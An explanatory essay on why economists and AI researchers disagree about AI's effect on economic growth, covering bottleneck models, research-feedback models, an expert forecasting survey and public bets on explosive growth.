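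Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more general version. They call the tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, every product requires tasks in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, infinite productivity in any one task makes output infinite. At 0.5, the formula gives the same doubling and tenfold rise as in the law firm example.

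| Work at which AI is infinitely productive | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% of GDP | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3. They cite estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, most of which are between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that these are upper limits for *σ*. They also point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously. That is what we would expect if production also depends on other inputs, and those inputs are holding output back.

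When *σ* is 0.3, infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. The lawyers in the example move into court when AI takes over their research, but in this calculation the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give a rise of about 48%. People who quote these two figures may agree about AI and *σ* but have asked different questions about what happens to the workers.

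### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

To estimate how automation affects growth, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones were automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity since then.

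Jones and Tonetti call measuring automation with ChatGPT "heroic", and their results are sensitive to its estimates. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the lead at 5 points or more across all the sectors they studied, but later cut that figure to 3.

They then simulate a future in which automation helps produce ideas and ideas make more automation worthwhile, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In a second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential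 tasks. (Infinite incomes mean the equations no longer describe a real economy.) Jones's slides for a talk that May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give a faster version of this simulation, with growth of 13% in 2040.

One number largely explains the difference between the two simulations. Growth eventually explodes if Φ, the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas, is above 1. Roughly,

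Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − *σ*)) / growth of output

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5% for growth in people's productivity and 3% for growth of output. At the automation rate of private business, 1.7% a year, Φ is just under 1. At 4%, roughly the rate in the computer industry, it is about 2. So two people could accept every equation in the paper and still disagree about whether growth will explode, because they expect machines to take over human tasks at different speeds.

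In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and thinks this difference explains nearly all of the gap. On this account, Jones's model would produce the blogger's forecast if it were given different inputs. The disagreement is substantive, and the progress of robots over the next few years will help to settle it.

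### Do economists and AI optimists talk past each other?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses Jones and Tonetti's paper to explain why the two groups make so little impression on each other. In the version Coey read, output was about 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey considers the model reasonable as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change an AI optimist's mind, since its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He suggests five ways to update it:

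- Firms could direct research at the tasks that hold output back. In the model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern.
- AI research could have its own feedback loop. The model lumps ideas about AI together with all others.
- AI could change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier findings or choose better hypotheses. The model keeps the past relationship between effort and discovery.
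- AI agents could count as digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI.
- People and machines could share a bottleneck task. In the model, one or the other does it.

Four of these are claims about how the economy will behave, and each could be false. For instance, firms have reason to aim research at bottlenecks, but research may not remove all of them. The suggestion about digital workers is partly about labels. Jones and Tonetti's "capital" already includes any machine that can do a human task, so a digital worker could be capital in their model. Without the words "labour" and "capital", the remaining questions are how many tasks an agent can do, what another copy costs, and how fast the number of copies can grow. Coey's separate equation for that growth, unlike the name "digital worker", is a substantive addition.

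The disagreement is largely substantive, because the optimists reject parts of Jones and Tonetti's model and expect machines to take over tasks faster. The two sides talk past each other only when someone treats the slower simulation as Jones and Tonetti's forecast. The two economists present their simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and quotes an economists' saying that it "takes a model to beat a model". Several such models exist, and most concern the automation of research.

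### When AI produces ideas

Most theories attribute long-run growth to new ideas, because an idea such as a better chip design can help everyone at once. But ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If only people can do research, growth is limited by how many people there are and how much they can invest in research.

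AI that does research could change this. Suppose AI researchers work on making AI more efficient, so that each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The first doubling takes 12 months. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings, in months | Result |
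|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, … | Progress slows |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, … | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.75, … | Progress keeps accelerating |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to no more than 48 months, however many doublings there are. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite within four years, which researchers call a *singularity*. Physical limits would stop the growth long before that, but a great deal could happen first.

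*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to many fields of research, where progress in one helps others, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler version of the condition, that every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

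This is the separate feedback loop for AI that Coey found missing in Jones and Tonetti. Growth can explode in both papers' models. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes once machines can do the last essential tasks. The papers' apparent disagreement about bottlenecks comes from different assumptions about how fast automation advances and whether AI research can race ahead of the rest of the economy.

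Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would, on its own, sustain accelerating progress once AI does the research: about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. Someone who put the software figure at 5% would clearly disagree with Forethought, however either of them defined "explosion".

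### Explosive growth without a research loop

Korinek and Suh reach 18% growth by a different route. In their model, AI can do a task once its capability exceeds the task's complexity. Like Jones and Tonetti, they use an elasticity below 1, so bottlenecks hold back output in their model too. Their scenarios differ in whether task complexity has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually do everything, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build more machines. Otherwise, some work always remains for people, and growth stays ordinary. The gap between 2% and 18% therefore comes from an assumption about human work. Someone who thinks there is no limit to how complex judgement or care can be will reject the 18% estimate but can still accept the model.

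Cunningham quotes a result from Epoch AI's GATE model that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This can be consistent with the bottleneck model, in which unlimited productivity in 30% of the work multiplies output by only 1.43. That increase is a *level effect*, a one-time rise in output. If it happened within two years, the economy would grow by about 20% a year over that period and then slow down. To keep growing that fast, the economy would have to keep automating more tasks or finding more ideas, which would be a *growth effect*. So one person can call AI's effect explosive and another can call it limited when both mean the same 43% rise in output.

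In a 2023 study, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek combine the two effects. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, which gives a level effect of 18%. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a 33% rise in their baseline.

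Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth with Ege Erdil in 2023, appeals to a longer history. At a Stanford seminar described in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he pointed out that growth sped up over the centuries as larger populations found more ideas, and more ideas supported larger populations. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can reinvest its output in making more of them. A data-centre chip costs about $50,000 and does roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. Besiroglu calculated that if software could use the chip's computing power as efficiently as a brain uses its own, the chip could produce as much value as a person and pay for itself within a year, so the economy's capacity could double every year.

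The calculation assumes that software will be as efficient as a brain, which is the hardest part to achieve. It also assumes that the billionth AI worker is worth as much as the first, whereas in a bottleneck model extra cognitive work loses value as it becomes abundant. Many economists at the seminar preferred to extrapolate from the steady growth of 2% or 3% since the Second World War, and were wary of reasoning from abilities that no AI system yet has. Besiroglu cited a survey in which leading growth economists expected growth of about 2% a year over the coming century. Most gave a 90% range of 1% to 4%, which leaves at most a 10% chance of growth outside that range, including explosive growth.

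### Objections to the research loop

Adding researchers doesn't necessarily speed up research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and a million AI researchers would have to share both.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that research steps often have to happen in order. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need to try one improvement before they can design the next. If two teams do the same work in parallel, they produce the same idea twice. Standard growth models leave out these limits and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

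Trammell argues that AI's effect on growth depends on how quickly people and AIs get better at dividing up research. If this ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, growth explodes, as the standard models predict. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it only sustains ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem to see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

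The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a singularity is harder to reach than models inspired by economics suggest. He stresses the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. A singularity requires the time per doubling of efficiency to keep shrinking toward zero. If training and testing a new system always took at least a month, efficiency could never double more than once a month. At that rate, it would still rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Someone who denies that there will be a singularity may therefore still expect changes that most people would call explosive.

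### Inputs, structure and scope

These estimates conflict because they use different inputs, rely on different models of what affects what, or cover different things.

| Estimates that seem to conflict | Source of the difference | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 | Inputs | Measuring which tasks firms automate and what they save |
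| Jones's 13% growth in 2040 and Bayesian Investor's 30% | Inputs | Whether robots can do general labour by about 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti's explosion by about 2060 and Davidson and colleagues' within six years | Structure and inputs | Whether AI research speeds up well ahead of the rest of the economy |
| Trammell's slower explosion and the standard one | Structure | Experiments with growing teams of AI agents |
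| A rise of a fifth and a rise of 48% from automating cognitive work | Scope | Saying what the displaced workers do |

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, writes that the range of economists' views is "not merely a forecasting disagreement", because it reflects different assumptions about factors such as task coverage, diffusion and innovation. But assuming that AI will take over 5% of tasks in ten years, or that it will speed up research, is itself a forecast. Making the question more precise can remove only differences of scope, so these differences would remain.

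In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth is 2.5% in 2075, but in their central version it eventually settles at about 19% a year. The economy takes a very long time to reach that rate because Φ is so close to 1. Someone quoting the 2.5% would seem to disagree with someone quoting the 19%, even though both figures come from the same run of the same model.

When an estimate omits an effect, it can be hard to tell whether the author chose not to estimate it or assumed it was zero. Aghion and colleagues call their estimate of 0.68 points a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to automate the production of ideas, so someone who includes that and gets 2 points doesn't contradict them. Acemoglu's formula leaves out the same thing, but he presents his result as a ceiling. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while dismissing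 its effect on research in a single sentence. If his 0.66% covers only savings on existing tasks, faster research would add to it without refuting it. If it is a ceiling on AI's total effect on productivity over ten years, he is predicting that AI's effect on research will add almost nothing to productivity in that time, and that prediction could be wrong.

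## Separating views about AI from views about the economy

An economist who expects AI to add little to growth may doubt that AI will get much better, or may think that even much better AI would do little for the economy. The growth forecast alone can't show which, because it depends on both beliefs.

Suppose Ruth forecasts American economic growth of 4% in 2030 and Omar forecasts 2.2%. They might both expect growth of 6% if AI can do most human work by then and 2% if it can't, while Ruth gives such AI a 50% chance and Omar gives it 5%. In that case they disagree only about AI. Or they might both give it a 50% chance, while Ruth thinks it would raise growth from 2% to 6% and Omar thinks it would raise growth only to 2.4%. Then they disagree only about the economy, although their overall forecasts are the same as before.

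The *conditional-forecast test* separates disagreements about AI from disagreements about the economy. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a particular event occurs. In the test, both people read the same description of future AI and predict what economic growth would be if it came true, to see whether they still disagree. The description has to cover what AI can do, not what it does to the economy, because a description in which AI had transformed every industry would settle most of the answer in advance.

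### "About the AI, not about the economics"

The economist Tom Cunningham compared the published forecasts, which run from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to the 30% growth in Epoch AI's model. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI will improve. Their views on AI's present economic effect, how quickly it spreads, and how well its services can replace human ones seemed to matter less.

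The forecasts at the two ends of the range are good evidence for this. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve. Both Acemoglu and the team of Aghion and Bunel, for example, extrapolate from what AI can already do, whereas in Epoch AI's model, machines do all human work by 2034. Forecasts with such different assumptions about AI were bound to give different growth rates.

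But published forecasts are weak evidence of why forecasters disagree, because few forecasters say what they would expect under the other side's assumptions. We can't tell from Acemoglu's 0.07 points what he would expect from full automation. Even forecasts that assume similar AI can differ widely. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, and expectations of future AI progress can't explain the gap because neither estimate includes any such progress.

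### What the survey asked

Karger and colleagues asked people the conditional question directly and reached the opposite conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. They had invited 4,866 experts, so those who took part may be unusual, but reweighting the economists to match the experience and region of those invited made little difference to the results.

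Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- *Slow progress:* AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate progress:* AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, make rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
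- *Rapid progress:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Under the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, and regulation or social norms might delay its use. As of December 2026, leading models already come close to the software part of the slow scenario.

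The respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast growth both overall and under each scenario. The table shows the average probability of rapid progress and the median forecasts of annual growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
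| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts assigned nearly the same probability to rapid AI progress. Their forecasts assuming such progress differed by 0.4 points for the late 2020s and by 1.8 points for the late 2040s. On a simple reading of the test, then, they disagree about economics.

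The gap for the 2040s is hard to interpret, however, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Forecasting growth for 2045 requires imagining fifteen more years of progress, and an AI expert may imagine much more of it than an economist does. The AI experts' forecasts for the 2040s were also higher under slow progress (2.6%, against the economists' 2.0%) and moderate progress (4.0%, against 2.8%), as we would expect if they thought AI would keep improving quickly after a slow start. Part of the 1.8-point gap may therefore be a disagreement about AI. The forecasts for the 2020s are a better test, and the two groups' forecasts for that decade were close.

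The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, which the medians don't show. About a quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, while another quarter expected about 3% or less.

In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Some mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, or shortages of chips and power. A few thought rapid progress could end in disaster, and one wrote that it might destroy most of civilization and reduce growth to zero. Someone can therefore forecast middling growth because they expect AI to have an enormous effect but don't know whether it will be good or bad.

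### Splitting up the variation

To find out how much each kind of disagreement matters, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and pooled the results. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then picking a forecaster, then drawing a growth rate from that person's distribution. Repeating this many times would give a wide spread of growth rates. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and it can be split into parts that add up to the total. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, the parts are:

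- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur

Most of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The disagreement between economists is nearly all about what growth would be in a given scenario. The same is true for AI experts, for the two groups combined, and for forecasts of labour force participation.

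| Forecast | Group | Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | Disagreement about which scenario will occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | Economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2030 | AI experts | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| Growth, 2030 | Both groups combined | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| Growth, 2050 | Economists | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | AI experts | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | Economists | 39.7% | 0.2% |
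| Labour force participation, 2050 | AI experts | 61.7% | 0.7% |

Experts' views are fairly close on economic growth up to 2030 but much further apart on whether people will still be working in 2050. A debate about "AI's effect on the economy" that treats these as one question would therefore obscure where experts disagree.

### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

Economists disagree about how fast AI will advance, although the 0.3% could give the opposite impression. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to have little effect on growth.

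A forecaster's overall growth forecast is roughly

growth without rapid progress + (chance of rapid progress × growth that rapid progress would add)

Suppose rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to economic growth. If one economist gives such progress a 10% chance and another gives it 20%, their overall growth forecasts differ by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, which few people would notice. If rapid progress would add 20 points instead, the same two probabilities would put their forecasts two points apart, and they would seem to disagree sharply.

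Variance uses squared distances, so if the effect of rapid progress were 20 times as large, the part of the variance that comes from disagreement about AI would be 400 times as large. The published shares imply that economists on average expect rapid progress to add just under one point. If everything else stayed the same, disagreement about AI would exceed disagreement about the economy once that effect passed about seven points.

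An invented example in the paper's appendix illustrates the reversal. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% to 8%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2.4% to 6%. Here disagreement about which scenario will occur makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios makes up only 3.1%. The method can therefore produce either result, depending on the forecasts.

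The survey's result depends on most of the economists' belief that even AI that surpasses people at most tasks would add only about a percentage point to growth. If they are wrong, the 0.3% figure greatly understates how much their disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters.

### Which disagreements the 16.1% includes

Karger and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about the effects of "highly capable AI systems", but their figures support a weaker claim. Of the 16.1 percentage points, only 5.6 come from forecasts under rapid progress, and the other 10.5 come from forecasts under slow or moderate progress. Economists who agree entirely about AI can still disagree about slow or moderate progress forecasts because they have different views on immigration or trade wars.

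Some of the disagreement seems to be about very capable AI, because the economists' forecasts are further apart under rapid progress. Calculated from the published shares, their standard deviation (a typical distance from the average forecast) is about 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.5 otherwise. Differing views on immigration alone would be unlikely to cause that increase.

The 16.1% also includes some disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The researchers asked for a full range of growth forecasts overall and under rapid progress, but not under slow or moderate progress, so they had to merge those two scenarios for this analysis. But economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of them giving answers between about 17% and 60%. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Moving 43 percentage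 points of probability from slow to moderate progress therefore changes a forecast by about 0.26 percentage points, which the researchers counted as disagreement within a scenario. A rough correction would raise the share for disagreement about AI from 0.3% to about 2%, still far below the share for disagreement about the economy.

The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the distributions, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. This matters for the AI experts because the cap reduces the measured effect of rapid progress for those who think it would be largest.

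### What "rapid" meant to the respondents

The conditional-forecast test works only if everyone imagines the same AI, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may not have. Each scenario combined several abilities, such as research, coding and robotics, and respondents were told to choose the best overall match because progress might be uneven. Two economists could both forecast growth under "rapid progress" while one imagined excellent software with clumsy robots and the other imagined both working well. They might agree about how each kind of AI would affect growth, yet give different forecasts because they understood "rapid" differently. That difference would be wrongly counted as a disagreement about economics.

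A scenario also covers a range of possibilities. When two people consider the rapid scenario, one may picture AI that barely meets its definition while the other pictures AI far beyond it.

The researchers think this had a limited effect. In their written explanations, most respondents who departed from the scenario assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests they pictured similar scenarios, but if many left out the capable robots, their forecasts of 3.3% or 3.5% are not for the scenario as written. In Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck model, AI that does only cognitive work raises output far less than AI that also does physical work.

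The probabilities are also ambiguous. Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts would pick a given scenario as the best match for 2030. If AI ended up slightly closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one, the panel should pick "rapid", even if much of that description had not come true. So the 14% is probably higher than the probability the economists would give the full scenario, and their growth forecasts "if progress is rapid" also cover outcomes that fall well short of it.

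In November 2025, a critic objected to similar wording in a related survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post about the panel, the critic saw no way to derive probabilities from what respondents had been asked. The institute that runs the panel then reworded its result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

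The study's summaries are also ambiguous about what rapid progress means. The abstract describes it as AI surpassing people at "many" cognitive and physical tasks, while the main text says "most". The difference is large if bottlenecks matter.

Following Chalmers's method, researchers could drop the labels and ask each respondent what share of today's work AI could do in the world they are imagining, and at what cost. They could then compare the growth forecasts of people who gave similar answers. Cunningham points out that there is no standard way to define AI capabilities and suggests using the length of task that AI can complete, so that the question becomes what happens when AI can do a month-long task. This measure is much more precise than "rapid", but it does not cover robots.

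### Later surveys

Experts have since become more confident of rapid progress without expecting much more growth by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In February 2026, 231 experts on the panel answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey, but economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys.

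That fits the arithmetic, since if rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, a ten-point increase in the probability of rapid progress should add only 0.1 points. The two surveys asked different people, so part of the difference in probabilities may come from who was on each panel rather than from a change in views.

Forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress were somewhat higher on the panel, at 4.0% for economists and 6.0% for AI experts. The 2-point gap between the groups was about as large as before. The median across all 231 experts was 5%.

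The panel returned to the question in June and July. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress was rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades. The experts therefore expect rapid progress to more than double growth, but they think growth close to the 18% or 30% of the large scenarios is very unlikely.

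### Whether the two findings conflict

Cunningham tried to explain the gap between forecasts from opposite ends of the public debate, while Karger and colleagues tried to explain how much the people they surveyed vary within a group, or within economists and AI experts combined. The AI experts in the survey gave rapid progress a 16% chance on average, hardly more than the economists did. Because the two groups' views about AI differed so little, Karger and colleagues couldn't have found that such a difference explains much. They concede that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress.

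The survey still provides evidence against a general version of Cunningham's claim, because it shows that people who consider rapid AI progress about equally likely, and who read the same description of it, can expect different economic growth. But for the widest gaps in the debate, there may be no single answer to whether the disagreement is about AI or economics, because the effects of the two beliefs multiply.

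Suppose an economist thinks rapid AI progress has a 14% chance of happening and would add one percentage point to growth, while someone at an AI company thinks it has a 50% chance and would add 20 points. The table shows how much growth each combination of these beliefs adds to an overall forecast.

| | Rapid progress adds 1 point | Rapid progress adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid progress | 0.14 points | 2.8 points |
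| 50% chance of rapid progress | 0.5 points | 10 points |

The two forecasts are almost ten points apart. Adopting only the insider's probability would raise the economist's forecast by just 0.36 points, while adopting only the insider's view of the effect would raise it by about 2.7. The remaining gap of nearly seven points closes only if the economist changes both beliefs. Evidence of fast AI progress alone would therefore barely change the economist's forecast, even if the economist found it convincing.

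It is also unclear whether the difference between one point and 20 is about economics. The insider may be imagining AI that can do everything people do, while the economist is imagining AI with important gaps. The model by the economists Korinek and Suh gives growth of 18% once machines can do every task. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything humans can, and concludes on reflection that "things would go bananas". If an economist who specializes in AI hadn't taken the idea literally, some survey respondents may not have either.

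Other people still disagree after agreeing on what to assume about AI. In *The Great Inflection*, Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher, debate what would happen to growth if AI could perform most of the cognitive work that people do now. They take such AI as given, so faster progress alone wouldn't settle their debate. But the work AI couldn't do might still limit growth, and that bottleneck would disappear if AI could do all of it. A survey could separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics by asking the same economists to forecast growth under AI that does 90%, 99% and 100% of today's work. If their forecasts rose towards 18% as the share approached 100%, much of their apparent disagreement with AI insiders would be about what AI will be able to do. If their forecasts stayed at 3.5%, it would be about economics.

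## What bets, prices and outcomes can show

Under the *expectation-and-action test*, a disagreement is substantive if the parties expect different observations or would make different choices in the same position. William James told the story of the squirrel to introduce a test of this kind. When a dispute seems endless, he suggested asking what practical difference it would make to anyone if one side rather than the other were right.

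Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still reach different decisions. They may weigh security against innovation differently, which is a disagreement about values, but their different jobs and budgets could also be enough to explain the difference. Asking both what the official should do removes that second explanation, which is why it matters that the question puts them "in the same position".

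Failing the test proves little when the two sides' predictions differ only in the distant future. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that AI added 0.1 percentage points to American growth in 2026. Omar expects that figure to stay the same, and Ruth expects it to double every two years. Their forecasts for 2030 differ by 0.3 points, a gap too small for anyone to detect in the official figures. Their forecasts for 2040 differ by almost 13 points. Someone who asked them only about the next four years would conclude that they agreed. Similarly, the two AI camps found no strong disagreement about the near future at their 2025 workshop.

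But Ruth does have reasons to act differently from Omar now. She might save less or change careers, and she should be willing to bet against him.

### Bets on growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll offered on the social network X to bet against explosive growth, and several people accepted. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho.

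The comparison with the earlier peak rules out recoveries from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 and then rose to 102, it would have grown by 16% but be only 2% above its old peak. Another clause defines "per person" as per human, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as part of the population. The parties also named the data series and agreed to wait for a later official estimate if the result is close.

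People who argue about AI without betting rarely need this much precision. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could also describe an economy that doubles twice during the decade, which would require growth of only about 15% a year. Douglas would have to specify which he meant before he and Moll could bet on it.

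The bet also shows that the labels "optimist" and "sceptic" convey little. Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. They cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% or 5%, about twice the usual rate, a more reasonable expectation.

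Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the dispute between MacAskill and Moll a "genuine and important disagreement". The terms of their bet support that, but don't show how large the disagreement is. At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, but their estimates could be as close as 21% and 19%. Stated probabilities are more informative. In their earlier debate, Clancy and Besiroglu used the same definition of explosive growth, and Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance while Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

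More people may have joined the bet since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), relaying an account by the economist Arnold Kling, lists the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. It gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000. Both figures are twice those from August, which would be consistent with a second bet on the same terms.

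The economist Bryan Caplan has made two older bets on world output. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one against Matthew Barnett, who expects AI workers to multiply much faster than people because software is cheap to copy. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of Caplan's other bet. All these bets were still open in December 2026.

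| Bet | The first party wins if | Stakes | Break-even chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person is 15% above its earlier peak | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use is 30% above its earlier yearly peak | $1,000 against $4,000, in an index fund | 20% | Start of 2043 |
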